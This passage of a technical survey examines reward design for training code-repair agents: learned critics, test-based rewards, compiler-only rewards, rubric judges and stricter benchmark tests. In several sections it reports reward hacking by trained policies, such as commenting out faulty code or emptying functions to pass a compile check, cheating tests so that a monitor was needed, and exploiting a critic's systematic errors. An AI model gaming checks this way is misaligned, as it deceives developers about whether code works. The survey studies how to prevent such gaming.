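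R4P did better on patches that changed more lines, probably because they gave it more to compare. Xu and colleagues recommend giving no reward for extremely short patches. This is a serious restriction for bug repair, since many good fixes change a single line, as does every patch in the timeout example.

The critic's verdicts were fairly stable. When the team repeated each judgement 32 times, 88.8% of the patches received the same verdict every time, and another 3.2% received a different verdict only once. Xiaomi had rejected a model judge because its verdicts varied between runs, but that judge had a different task. Repeating the judgements doesn't measure the critic's accuracy, since it can make the same mistake each time.

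### An agent trained without running tests

To test whether these verdicts could train a policy, Xu and colleagues built a simple agent called Mini-SE on top of Qwen3-32B. The agent can search for a function or class by name and replace text in a file, but it cannot run code. They trained it on 4,578 issues from R2E-Gym, another collection of repair tasks, with eight rollouts per issue in each step. R4P supplied every reward, taking less than a second per patch.

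After nearly 300 steps of training, Mini-SE resolved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task, 10 points more than before. That score comes from the benchmark's tests, so the agent had learned more than how to earn high rewards from its critic. When R4P was also used to choose among 16 attempts, the score rose to 32.8%.

This is good evidence that a learned critic can improve a repair policy on its own. It does not show that the critic was as good as tests would have been, because the team reported no run in which the same agent learned from test results. It also does not show how well a critic would work on issues that never had tests. R2E-Gym comes with environments for running code, although the team did not use them, and issues from projects with little testing may differ from R2E-Gym's in ways that affect the critic.

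The experiment also does not use a critic's ability to grade failures. R4P only accepts or rejects each patch, so the policy learns as little from a group of patches that are all rejected as from a group that fails every test. Xu and colleagues wanted absolute verdicts to avoid rewarding wrong patches for being better than others, a risk that comes with finer grades.

R4P is also limited because it evaluates only the finished patch, so it cannot train an agent to write and run tests well. For agents that test as part of their work, Xu and colleagues suggest combining the critic with harder issues that have good tests.

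### Security repairs

A test for an ordinary bug checks that the program gives the right result, but a test for a vulnerability has to show that an attacker can no longer exploit the flaw. Public data sets often contain only the code before and after the fix. Masud and colleagues list *Vul-R2* (2025) among the systems that work under these conditions. They say the usual reward for such systems combines a similarity or retrieval score with a verifier by rescaling the parts and adding them.

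Many security fixes are small, such as one added bounds check, so a patch that omits the check can still closely resemble the reference patch and get a high similarity score. A verifier, which is a model that reads the code and judges whether the flaw has been fixed, can penalise that patch. But the lack of tests also makes the verifier's output hard to check. If it accepts a patch that leaves the flaw in place, a developer may have no independent result that would reveal the error.

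### Where the labels come from

Critics like R4P do not need tests when they judge a patch, but they needed them in training:

| Project | What the critic sees | Source of its labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL, Le and colleagues | one program | test results | spreads a test reward over tokens |
| RePair, Zhao and colleagues | one program | compile and test results | reward; stopping repairs |
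| SWE-Gym, Pan and colleagues | one trajectory | test results | choosing among attempts |
| R4P, Xu and colleagues | four patches | test results | reward; choosing among attempts |

A learned critic still has an advantage over testing every patch, because a developer can run tests on a few thousand tasks, train the critic on the results and then use it on any number of issues that have no tests. But the critic may also learn the tests' errors. R4P and the critic by Pan and colleagues were both trained on labels from SWE-Gym, where Zhang and colleagues found many tests that reject correct patches and others that accept wrong ones.

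Whether a critic repeats such errors depends on whether it can predict them from its input. Suppose that tests reject 20% of correct patches for reasons that neither the issue nor the patch reveals, such as a private flag that the test checks for. Since the critic cannot identify these patches, its best estimate for any correct patch is an 80% chance of passing. If it accepts every patch it scores above 50%, it will accept all the correct ones, which makes it more reliable than its labels.

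Now suppose that tests rarely check default values, so 90% of patches like C pass. The critic can recognise such patches, and it will accept them because it predicts that they will pass. A critic trained on test results can therefore average out accidental errors in those results, but it will tend to learn the systematic ones, which are also the ones a policy can exploit.

R4P's accuracy figures cannot show how much of each occurs, because they measure agreement with tests. If R4P correctly rejected a bad patch that had passed the tests, the rejection would be counted as an error. Xu and colleagues also recognise that a fixed critic may become less reliable as the policy improves, and they propose recalibrating it periodically on issues with good tests. Their method would then depend on tests throughout training.

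A critic can also learn from records of people working with coding agents, as OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes. The team divided the records into segments, each running from a user's request to the end of the agent's work on it. They labelled every segment for 24 features of the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or making changes nobody had asked for. They could link only about 6% of the segments to whether a pull request was merged, and about 4% to whether the agent's code survived in the project. The critic learned to predict both the features and these outcomes.

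OpenHands measured how often a critic would score a successful segment higher than an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Critics trained only on benchmark data achieved between 0.45 and 0.48 on the real outcomes. Training on merges raised this to 0.58, and training on code survival raised it to 0.69. Critics trained on benchmark labels learned almost nothing about which work people would keep, partly because people keep or discard code for reasons other than correctness, such as a project's conventions or a change of plan. Survival is also a flawed label, since faulty code can remain in a project unnoticed.

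The critic trained on code survival and behaviour also worked on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, it picked a successful attempt out of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. When the agent stopped at the first attempt that scored high enough, it did 17.7 points better than random and needed 1.35 attempts on average. OpenHands reports using the critic to choose among attempts, stop early and prompt further refinement, but not for reinforcement learning, so this work does not test whether labels from human behaviour can train a better repair policy.

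## The case for combining tests with a critic

Tests can pass a patch that hides an error instead of fixing it, and a critic trained on test results tends to learn the tests' systematic mistakes. Many developers conclude that training needs both. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, makes the most general case for this view. The team asks for three properties in a reward. A reward is scalable if developers can afford to compute it for every rollout, faithful if it reflects what the user wanted, and robust if it stays faithful while a policy trains against it. Each common source of judgement falls short on one of them:

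| Source | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | yes | only to a thin layer of intent | fairly |
| Model judge | yes | yes | no |
| Review by human experts | no | yes | yes |

Even a test that catches the wrong default in the timeout example would not check whether the fix is easy to read.

The team also argues that no fixed reward works indefinitely. A stronger policy either finds the gap between the reward and the user's intent, or earns full marks so often that the reward no longer separates good patches from bad ones. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding the verifier as the policy improves, which the team calls co-evolution. Its own experience suggests that "fairly robust" overstates how well tests resist cheating, since its policies learned to cheat them and it had to add a monitor for cheating. The team updated that monitor between rounds of training but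 lists regular updates of its model judges as future work, so co-evolution is so far more a proposal than a tested method.

Developers have combined tests and critics in several ways, which differ mainly in how much control over the reward the critic gets.

### Dividing credit within a patch

*BOOSTAPR* trains two critics before reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes four patches for each bug, and a script runs the tests. One critic learns to predict a score based on whether the patch applies, what share of the tests it passes and how large it is. The other learns which blocks of changed lines matter. Every block in a passing patch counts as good. For a failing patch, the script reads the traceback (the list of function calls that led to the error) and marks the changed blocks on that path as bad.

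During reinforcement learning, the whole-patch critic sets the reward and the line critic divides it among the blocks:

share of a block = exp(block score / 0.5) / sum of exp(block score / 0.5) over all blocks

Suppose the whole-patch critic gives a patch 0.8 and the line critic gives its two blocks 1.0 and 0.5. The blocks' shares are 73% and 27%, so they receive 0.58 and 0.22, which still add up to 0.8 because the line critic cannot change the total.

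The most useful results come from runs on the same 32-billion-parameter model and SWE-Gym tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GRPO reached 36.1%. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, reached 38.3% with the whole-patch critic and 40.7% with the line critic added. The 36.1% and 38.3% runs used different training algorithms, so comparing them does not isolate the whole-patch critic's effect. The line critic's contribution is clearer, because adding it to GRPO brought a similar gain, from 36.1% to 38.4%.

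The line critic's contribution is small. In one pair of runs, adding it gained 30 tasks and lost 18. The paper reports a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, but the usual test on those counts gives at least 0.08. The average over three runs is more convincing. The gain was larger on Defects4J, a set of 835 Java bugs, where the score rose from 19.2% to 24.8% even though the training tasks were all in Python.

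The quality of the line labels also mattered. Human checkers agreed with 82% of the sampled labels taken directly from tracebacks, and with 64% of those the script assigned when only the failing function was known. The line critic added 3.6 points on bugs that resembled training examples with good tracebacks, and 1.1 points on the rest.

*BOOSTAPR* combines tests with critics only indirectly. It uses test results to label the critics' training data, but the critics' scores replace test runs as the reward during the 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The whole-patch critic receives only the patch, not the issue. Adding the issue to its input lowered the final score from 40.7% to 39.4%, perhaps because the critic then gave higher scores to patches for easy bugs. Without the issue, however, a critic usually lacks the information to determine, for example, that a timeout should default to 30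 instead of 0. It can still learn what good patches tend to look like, which may be enough for a short run but not for a long one.

### Trusting the critic when it agrees with the tests

Cao and He run the tests on every training rollout and let the critic adjust the result. The adjusted advantage is:

adjusted advantage = test advantage + 0.5 × agreement × critic advantage

The critic advantage is calculated in the same way as the test advantage, but from the critic's scores instead of the test results. Agreement is the rank correlation between the two advantages within the group. It is 1 if the two rankings of the patches are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

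Take the earlier group in which one patch of four passed, and suppose the critic scores the passing patch 0.9 and the others 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The agreement is 0.77:

| Test result | Critic's score | Test advantage | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.9 | +1.73 | +2.28 |
| fail | 0.6 | −0.58 | −0.40 |
| fail | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| fail | 0.1 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

The policy now learns more from the failures, because the near miss gets a smaller penalty than the hopeless attempts. If the critic had ranked the passing patch last, the agreement would be negative and the formula would invert the critic's scores, so a poor critic cannot easily pull the policy towards failing patches.

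The formula helps less with the hardest bugs. When all four patches fail, the test results do not vary, so the correlation is undefined. Cao and He give no rule for this case. Setting the agreement to zero would be cautious, but the policy would then learn nothing from the group, just as with tests alone.

The critic trains alongside the policy, on the policy's latest patches. It learns to predict the test result, to score passing patches at least 0.2 above failing ones, and to classify the type of failure. During training, the rank correlation between its scores and the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71.

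With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method resolved 18.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and training on tests alone resolved 14.6%. Part of that difference comes from using the critic after training, to choose which patches to run and to advise on another try. Two ablations, each changing one part of the method, are more informative about the reward. Removing the critic from the advantage lowered the result to 15.0%. Keeping it but fixing the agreement at 1, so that the policy always relied on it, gave 15.8%. Most of the critic's benefit therefore depended on checking it against the tests. The gaps between the full method and the ablations, and between the ablations themselves, are only two to ten tasks, so the experiment is worth repeating on a larger benchmark.

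### When the only rule is a compiler

Some repair tasks have no tests, and the only available rule is that the code must compile. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) used 1,110 failures from an internal build system for training and 400 for evaluation. A policy can make the code compile by commenting out the faulty line or replacing a function with an empty one. When the reward depended only on compiling, the share of patches that compiled rose early and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or dropped slightly.

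Their main reward therefore has three levels. A patch gets 0 if it does not compile and 0.5 if it does. A language model then compares the compiling patch with the developer's repair and adds another 0.5 if the two do the same thing.

A language model also scores each step of an attempt that compiles between 0 and 1, according to whether the step went in the right direction and produced new information. These scores shift credit between steps without changing the reward. If two equally long steps score 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and their weights are 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. If the attempt has a negative advantage, the weights are swapped, so the poor step gets the larger penalty.

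The complete procedure raised accuracy from 38.5% to 53.5%. Starting from the same partly trained model, a run with step scores reached 53.0% and a run without them reached 48.0%. The step scores also shortened the average attempt from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The middle level of the reward contributed little to accuracy, since a run without it reached 47.5%, two tasks fewer than the 48.0% run. These tasks have no tests, so all these figures depend on a judgement of whether a repair is correct. A lenient judge would inflate them, and if the model that supplied the reward also graded the evaluation, the policy could raise its score by learning which wrong repairs that model accepts.

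A critic can also write and run its own tests, but these help only if it uses them properly. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge for whole projects that models build from a written specification. When the judge only read the code, it passed programs that looked right but did not work. When first told to run tests, it picked the best of up to four versions for 57.9% of projects, but it sometimes repaired a program before scoring it or dismissed failing tests as unimportant. A refined prompt, which also told it to check the program as a whole and leave the code unchanged, raised the figure to 67.4%. A still longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

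### Scoring how the policy works

Whether a patch is correct is an unreliable measure of how well the model worked on it. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou whose reward covers both the process and the result.

The largest part of the reward is rule-based. An attempt earns the main score only if the patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. Other rules subtract points for faults such as repeated text or broken tool calls. A failed attempt can earn partial credit for finding the right files and passing some of the tests. The partial credit for tests has to stay small because an empty patch would earn some of it.

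A trained critic can assess behavior that is hard to capture in fixed rules. Its rubric, built from recurring faults in real attempts, has three parts: diagnosing and reproducing the bug, checking the fix, and execution strategy. Typical faults are scanning large files blindly, running tests without first checking the environment, and skipping a targeted test after a fix.

An off-the-shelf model did not apply the rubric strictly, so the team trained the judge by reinforcement learning on attempts that people had annotated. The judge's own reward is:

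reward = share of the annotated faults that it found − λ × number of false alarms

For an attempt with no annotated faults, the first term is 1. If people marked four faults and the judge finds three and adds one false alarm, it scores 0.75 − λ, for example 0.55 when λ = 0.2. Because the labels come from people, the judge does not reproduce a test suite's errors, but it does learn the annotators' view of good practice and may therefore penalize an unusual but effective way of working.

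In the team's own comparison, the finished model came second to Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. That rank is weak evidence about the judge because it reflects the whole training programme, including more than 100,000 environments and several specialist models merged into one. The team also found that many of its early training problems came from the sandbox, the isolated environment that runs the code. About 16% of sampled early rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Repairs brought the error rate below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. Fixing such errors in the sandbox is better than relying on a critic to offset them.

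### Checking tasks before training

A critic can also improve a test reward without scoring patches. The Qwen Team built a judge that inspects each task before training. It works as an agent inside the task's environment, where it can read files, run commands and study the tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instruction requires. The team found tasks whose instructions pointed to private Slack discussions, and tests that expected a typo in the output.

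The team compared several versions of the judge with human annotations. These are the results for the question about the tests, with each verdict decided by a vote among three runs:

| Information given to the judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| task only | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| task and worked examples | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| task, examples and reference patch | 75.9% | 87.2% |

Precision is the share of approved tasks whose tests matched the instruction, and recall is the share of matching tasks that the judge approved. About a quarter of the tasks approved by the last version still had unsuitable tests, though the sample was small, with 41 correct approvals out of 54. The same version did much better at judging the clarity of instructions, with 100% precision and 83.1% recall.

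The reference patch gave the best balance of the two measures. Precision may matter more for a filter, though, because a wrongly approved task gives the policy false rewards throughout training, while rejecting a good task only shrinks a large collection. The version with examples alone was slightly more precise.

A policy trained with reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained on unfiltered tasks, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Bad tasks were most common among those the policy never solved, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym. Developers who keep unsolved tasks as "hard" examples may therefore be keeping many broken ones.

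### Different rewards at different stages

Yang and colleagues keep the signals separate by running NVIDIA's model-judged stage before the test-based one. They train one domain at a time because answers within a domain have similar lengths and take similar times to check, which leaves fewer processors idle, and because engineers can choose settings that suit each domain. They also report that a new stage rarely undoes what the model learned in earlier ones.

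Separate stages let a developer use a critic on bugs without tests and keep tests for the rest. A later test stage might also correct bad habits that the policy learned from the critic, but the SWE-bench Verified scores of NVIDIA's model barely changed between the two stages, so they do not show this benefit. The model scored 50.2%, compared with 38.8% for another NVIDIA model with the same pretrained base, but the two differ in much more than the order of their rewards.

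### A second reward to exploit

The main objection to combining the signals is that it gives a policy two sets of errors to exploit. Suppose a developer averages the test result and the critic's score. In a group of four failing patches, the critic gives one patch 0.9 and the others 0.1, so the rewards are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. GRPO turns these into +1.73 for the first patch and −0.58 for the others, as if only the first patch had passed. Halving the critic's weight does not change these values, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is halved too.

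Supporters of combined rewards reply that the order of the checks can limit the damage. If the critic scores only patches that have already passed the tests, a failing patch earns nothing however much the critic likes it. Li and colleagues apply this principle with a compiler in place of tests. Other designs limit the critic differently:

| Project | What the critic controls | What limits its errors |
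|---|---|---|
| *BOOSTAPR* | the whole reward and its division among lines | a penalty for moving far from the starting policy |
| Cao and He | an adjustment to the advantage | agreement with the tests in the same group |
| Li and colleagues | half the reward, and the credit for each step | the patch must compile first |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | part of the reward, for conduct | the test score carries the most weight |
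| *The Verification Horizon*, task judge | which tasks enter training | the policy cannot affect its verdicts |

How much a critic adds to tests depends on whether the two make the same errors. Suppose tests accept 80% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, a critic accepts 90% and 30%, and a patch must pass both. If their errors are independent, the combined reward accepts 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of correct patches and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong ones. The factor b − a from the noise formula then rises from 0.5 with tests alone to 0.63. If the critic instead accepts exactly the same wrong patches as the tests, the combined reward still accepts 72% of correct patches but 30% of wrong ones, and the factor falls to 0.42. The reward is worse than with tests alone because the critic rejects some correct patches and catches no wrong ones that the tests miss.

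Comparing a critic with the tests cannot reveal errors that the critic learned from those tests. If both accept patch C, the formula used by Cao and He counts this as strong agreement and raises the patch's reward further. A judge that is trained on human annotations, or that compares the patch with the developer's repair, is more likely to detect the wrong default.

Checking in order also doesn't correct the errors of the first rule. Under the three-level reward of Li and colleagues, a patch that compiles only because it deletes the faulty code earns 0.5. If the group includes a correct repair and the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the shortcut's advantage is only +0.30. If no repair is correct and only the shortcut compiles, its advantage is +1.73. Most groups are of this second kind early in training and on hard bugs, when the policy is most likely to learn bad behavior.

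Cao and He's experiments offer some support for the Qwen Team's call to keep updating the verifier. When they trained the critic first and the policy afterwards, the policy resolved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 18.3% when the two trained together. They also saw no reward hacking in 400 steps of training, and suggest that regular test results kept the critic accurate.

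## Bugs with many valid repairs

Two developers who fix the same bug separately will often write different code. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed syntactically from the developers' fixes, and some changed a different part of the program. A reward that accepted only the developers' exact code would have rejected about a quarter of these correct patches, though the share could be higher or lower for other bugs.

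Combining tests with a critic does not automatically solve this problem. If a patch must satisfy both, a valid patch that the tests reject still gets no reward. A reward for bugs with many valid repairs has to accept correct patches that look unlike the reference without also accepting wrong ones.

### Scoring the example patches

In the timeout example, text similarity ranks the wrong patch C far above the valid patch B, which scores 0.49. Even the original faulty code, `config["timeout"]`, scores 0.71. A policy that changed nothing would therefore receive a higher reward than one that wrote patch B, unless a separate rule penalised unchanged code.

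A test can be just as misleading if it checks how the code is written. Suppose a test replaces the configuration with a stand-in object that records every call, then checks the record for a call to `.get`. Patch B never calls `.get`, so it fails the test even though the program behaves correctly. The table compares several possible rewards, using the verdicts a competent critic would probably give.

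| Reward | A (reference) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity to A | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Test that a missing key gives 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test for the call `.get("timeout", 30)` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for any call to `.get` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic, if the issue states the default | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic, if the issue does not state it | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

If two of the four rollouts in a group produce B and the other two produce C, the behavioural test gives each B an advantage of +1 and each C an advantage of −1. Text similarity and the test for any call to `.get` both reverse these signs. All four patches fail the test for the exact call, so the policy learns nothing from them.

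The last row of the table shows a weakness of critics. If the issue describes only a crash when the timeout is missing, patch C appears to solve the problem. A critic that can search the repository might find the intended default in the documentation, but one that sees only the issue and the patch cannot check what default was intended.

If neither the issue nor the repository mentions a default of 30, the policy can't know that the developers chose it either, so a test that expects that value rewards a lucky guess. Showing the critic the reference patch solves the problem only for the critic, which can then see the intended default and still accept a fix written differently.

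### A model's judgement against text similarity

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a judge of this kind against a text comparison. They were training NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the predecessors of Nemotron-Cascade 2, and wanted to avoid running tests in many containers. As in SWE-RL, the policy received the issue and the relevant files and wrote its edits in one response.

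The reward follows four rules:

- 1 if the patch is identical to the reference patch
- 0 if it leaves the code unchanged
- −1 if a script cannot parse it
- otherwise, a similarity score between 0 and 1

Wang and colleagues compute the similarity score by giving another model, Kimi-Dev-72B, the issue, the files, the reference patch and the new patch, and asking whether the new patch resolves the issue. They specify in the prompt that the solution need not be the same as the reference. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "YES". They call this semantic similarity, although it is an estimate of whether the new patch is correct, made with the reference patch as a guide.

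For the comparison, the team trained an intermediate 14-billion-parameter model with each type of score. They also tried a cutoff that turned any score below 0.5 into 0. They then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified in two ways. In one, the model received the files that needed changing. In the other, it received the four files that a search step had ranked highest. The table gives the average resolve rate over four attempts per bug and, after the slash, the share of bugs that at least one of the four attempts fixed:

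| Reward | Cutoff at 0.5 | Correct files given | Top four files from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 41.7% / 55.8% | 38.8% / 54.4% |
| Text similarity | no | 42.6% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 54.0% |
| Text similarity | yes | 42.8% / 58.0% | 41.6% / 55.2% |
| Model's judgement | no | 43.0% / 58.6% | 42.3% / 56.4% |
| Model's judgement | yes | 42.9% / 57.0% | 42.1% / 56.8% |

The model's judgement did slightly better than text similarity on average. Its lead over text similarity without a cutoff was 0.4 points when the model received the correct files and 1.1 points when the files came from the search. Text similarity did better with a cutoff, which reduced the leads to 0.2 and 0.7 points, or between one and four bugs out of 500. Text similarity alone produced most of the improvement over the starting model, 2.8 of the 3.5 points in the search setting.

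Wang and colleagues give no error margins, but another of their experiments suggests how much such scores can vary. They kept the judge as the reward and changed only the maximum length of the training prompts. When the model was given the correct files, the average resolve rate ranged from 42.8% to 44.1%, with no steady trend as the prompts grew longer. This 1.3-point range is wider than the 0.4 points that separated the four reward designs in the same setting. The comparison of reward designs is therefore only weak evidence that the judge is better.

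The cutoff raised all four figures for text similarity by 0.2 to 1.2 points. It lowered three of the four figures for the judge and raised the other by 0.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 is mostly noise, whereas a low score from the judge is still informative. Their explanation is plausible, but the differences are too small to prove it.

A cutoff can also lower the advantage of an unusual valid repair. Suppose a group contains patch C, patch B and two unrelated patches, with similarity scores of 0.98, 0.49, 0.2 and 0.1. Without a cutoff, B gets an advantage of +0.14. With one, its score drops to 0 and its advantage to −0.58, the same as for the unrelated patches. The small average gain from the cutoff may therefore hide losses on bugs with many valid repairs.

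The team also used text similarity to select bugs for reinforcement learning. It kept a bug only if fewer than four of eight sampled patches scored above 0.5 in similarity, and it treated the bugs it kept as the harder ones. A bug with many valid repairs can look hard by this measure even when most of the sampled patches are correct, so the selection may have given the judge more opportunities to help than an ordinary set of bugs would.

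The judge is given the reference patch, so the experiment compares two ways of using a known fix and does not show how well a critic would do without one. R4P is not given a reference patch, so it can score patches for bugs that nobody has fixed yet, but it has to infer the intended behaviour.

### Comparing structure instead of text

A fixed rule can also be based on more than the wording of a patch. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed such a rule in *SeCuRepair* for security vulnerabilities in C and C++, where large collections of past fixes rarely include tests or a working build. They object to text similarity for the usual reason, and also distrust model judges, citing a 2024 study in which leading models often failed to tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. A judge that cannot make this distinction is of little use as a reward, though newer models may do better.

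SeCuRepair's reward is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the patch shares with the reference
- the share of the reference's syntax tree that also appears in the patch
- the share of the reference's data flow, meaning the paths by which values pass from one variable to another, that also appears in the patch
- the similarity of the two control-flow graphs, which map the order in which statements can run

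A patch that does not parse gets 0. Comparing two control-flow graphs exactly could take far too long during training, so the team uses a fast approximation that counts matching patterns of neighbouring statements.

SeCuRepair does not handle Python, but its method can be tried on the timeout example. Python's parser divides patch A into five nested expressions: the whole call, `config.get`, `config`, `"timeout"` and `30`. Patch B contains the last three, and patch C contains `config.get`, `config` and `"timeout"`, so both match three of the five and score 0.6. This is fairer to B than text similarity, which scores it far below C.

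C still does better on the other three scores. It shares longer word sequences with A, and it has the same data flow and control flow, because changing 30 to 0 alters neither. A structural comparison can recognise a repair that uses different names or formatting, but it helps much less when two developers choose different constructions or when the whole error is one constant.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning (GRPO). Reinforcement learning raised CodeBLEU, a similarity score for code, from 29.6% to 36.1% on one collection of vulnerabilities and from 25.9% to 31.3% on another. In a step-by-step comparison, switching from BLEU alone to the full reward improved CodeBLEU by a relative 7.67%.

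This last result is weaker than it looks because CodeBLEU combines matches in word sequences, syntax trees and data flow. A policy rewarded for matching the reference's syntax tree and data flow should therefore score higher on CodeBLEU whether or not its repairs are better. Training with the full reward also seems to have started from a model already trained with BLEU, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

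The team also asked four experts to score repairs from 1 to 5 for how closely their meaning matched the reference, without telling them which system had written each one. The team counted a score of 3 or more as a workable draft. By this measure, 58% of SeCuRepair's repairs were workable, compared with 50% of GPT-4o's and 20% of those from VulMaster, an earlier system trained to imitate developers' fixes. Only 31 of SeCuRepair's 309 repairs received a 5.

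These ratings support the training method as a whole but do not show how much the reward contributed. Yang and colleagues did not run tests on the repairs, so nobody knows how many removed the vulnerability. Their experiments show that a rule can reward more than matching words, but they did not train a version with a learned critic, so it is still unknown whether such a rule works better than one.

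### Tests that demand one particular fix

Wu and colleagues explain in their audit of patch correctness that a test may distinguish the original code from the reference patch and still depend on an interface or message that only the reference uses. They add that comparing a patch's behaviour directly with the reference's can mislead, because the two may return different results that are both acceptable, or differ on inputs the requirement doesn't cover. When behaviour differs, someone therefore still has to inspect the patch and decide whether it is wrong.

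SWE-bench Verified contains an example from the astronomy library Astropy. When a user removed a required column from a time series, the program printed a confusing error, which in some cases said that it expected 'time' but found 'time'. Someone filed an issue requesting a less misleading message. The developers rewrote the message to list the required columns and the columns found. Their test compares the new message word for word, so a patch that explained the problem just as clearly in different words would fail.

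Tests that reject correct patches seem to be common, since OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench and the study of SWE-Gym by Zhang and colleagues each flagged more than half of the tasks. Both counted tasks, so neither shows what share of a policy's correct patches the tests would reject during training.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran into the same problem while trying to make tests stricter. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025 had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), and the top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

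GPT-5 had the reference patch while writing the tests, so there was a risk that it would test for details of that patch. To reduce this risk, the team told the model to find and loosen requirements for exact error messages, unnecessary requirements about order, and other ties to the reference. The team also had the model write altered versions of the reference patch, then used a majority vote of three model judgements to decide whether each version behaved the same as the original. If an equivalent version failed a test, a model rewrote the test to accept it.

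Even after these steps, people who inspected all 500 test suites found 53 that still required something specific to the reference patch. One was for the testing tool pytest, which crashed when displaying certain binary data. The developers fixed the crash with a function that displays the data safely, and set it to shorten the text to 42 characters. The issue did not specify that limit, and the function's usual limit is 240. But a new test required the output to stay within 42 characters, so it would reject a valid fix that kept the usual limit.

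Yu and colleagues report a false negative rate of 10.6%, which is the share of tasks (53 of 500) whose tests rejected at least one correct patch. A suite counts once whether it rejects one unusual repair or every repair except the reference, so the rate does not measure the share of correct patches rejected. GPT-5 had also extended these suites, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the benchmark's original tests are too narrow.

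The team corrected the 53 suites. The stricter tests rejected 1,683 patches without those tasks and 2,184 with the corrected suites included, so the corrected suites caught about 500 more patches that the original tests had missed. A test suite can have one assertion that is too narrow and still be useful otherwise, and discarding the whole task would lose the useful assertions along with the narrow one.

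A thorough test can be hard to tell from a narrow one. In one Django task, the developers' patch changes how Django passes a database password to another program and converts the password to text. The original tests use only text passwords. A stricter test uses a number, and 25 patches that leave out the conversion fail it. Yu and colleagues call these patches wrong because the other program accepts only text. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably see the conversion as an extra safeguard.

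*SWE-ABS* also offers some evidence for critics. On a sample of 100 altered patches, the models and people agreed 98% of the time on whether a patch behaved like the reference. These patches were small variations on the reference, and in one example the only difference was a missing comment. A policy's repairs can differ much more from the reference, which makes them harder to judge.

### Writing down what a valid patch must do

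People also disagree about which patches are valid. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied this at Google with bugs found by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as memory errors. Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubric, or list of requirements, for five bugs and used it to judge 52 patches. All the patches had already passed the test that exposed the bug.

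The three raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters disagreed about the cause of the bug, whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and requirements unrelated to the program's output. Some misread the code. When two raters used the same rubric, their agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. Three new raters with carefully prepared shared rubrics reached 0.66.

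Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the developers' fix. One developer corrected the draft and another checked the corrections. The same model then judged each patch against the finished rubric. People changed 44 of the 50 drafts, and one of their tasks was to remove requirements that applied only to the developers' own fix. Without these corrections, the judge could have rejected valid patches that differed from that fix, as a narrow test does.

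The team compared the judge with people on 115 patches for 48 bugs, all of which had passed the failing test. Three raters used the same rubrics and settled any disagreements by discussion:

| Patches | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters unanimous from the start (70% of patches) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| All 115 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The judge had high recall, accepting nearly all the valid patches, including those that people had argued about. Its precision was lower because, over the whole set, about one in three of the patches it accepted was invalid.

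The judge's precision of 0.65 is still better than the test's on these patches. The published figures imply that about two in five of the 115 patches were valid, so accepting every patch that passed the test would have given a precision of around 0.4. They also imply that the judge accepted roughly 31% of the invalid patches. On this set, the factor b − a from the noise formula would be about 0.93 − 0.31 = 0.62 for the judge and 0 for the test, because every patch had already passed the test. The set contains too few valid patches for these estimates to be precise.

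A rubric can also be stricter than the bug requires. One of Google's example rubrics is for a bug where the program reads a variable before setting it. The rubric requires the patch to set the right value, but it also specifies which C++ technique and file to use. A patch that set the same value in the constructor could behave identically and still fail. A policy trained with this rubric would learn the team's conventions along with how to fix the bug, though the team may have good reasons to insist on its style.

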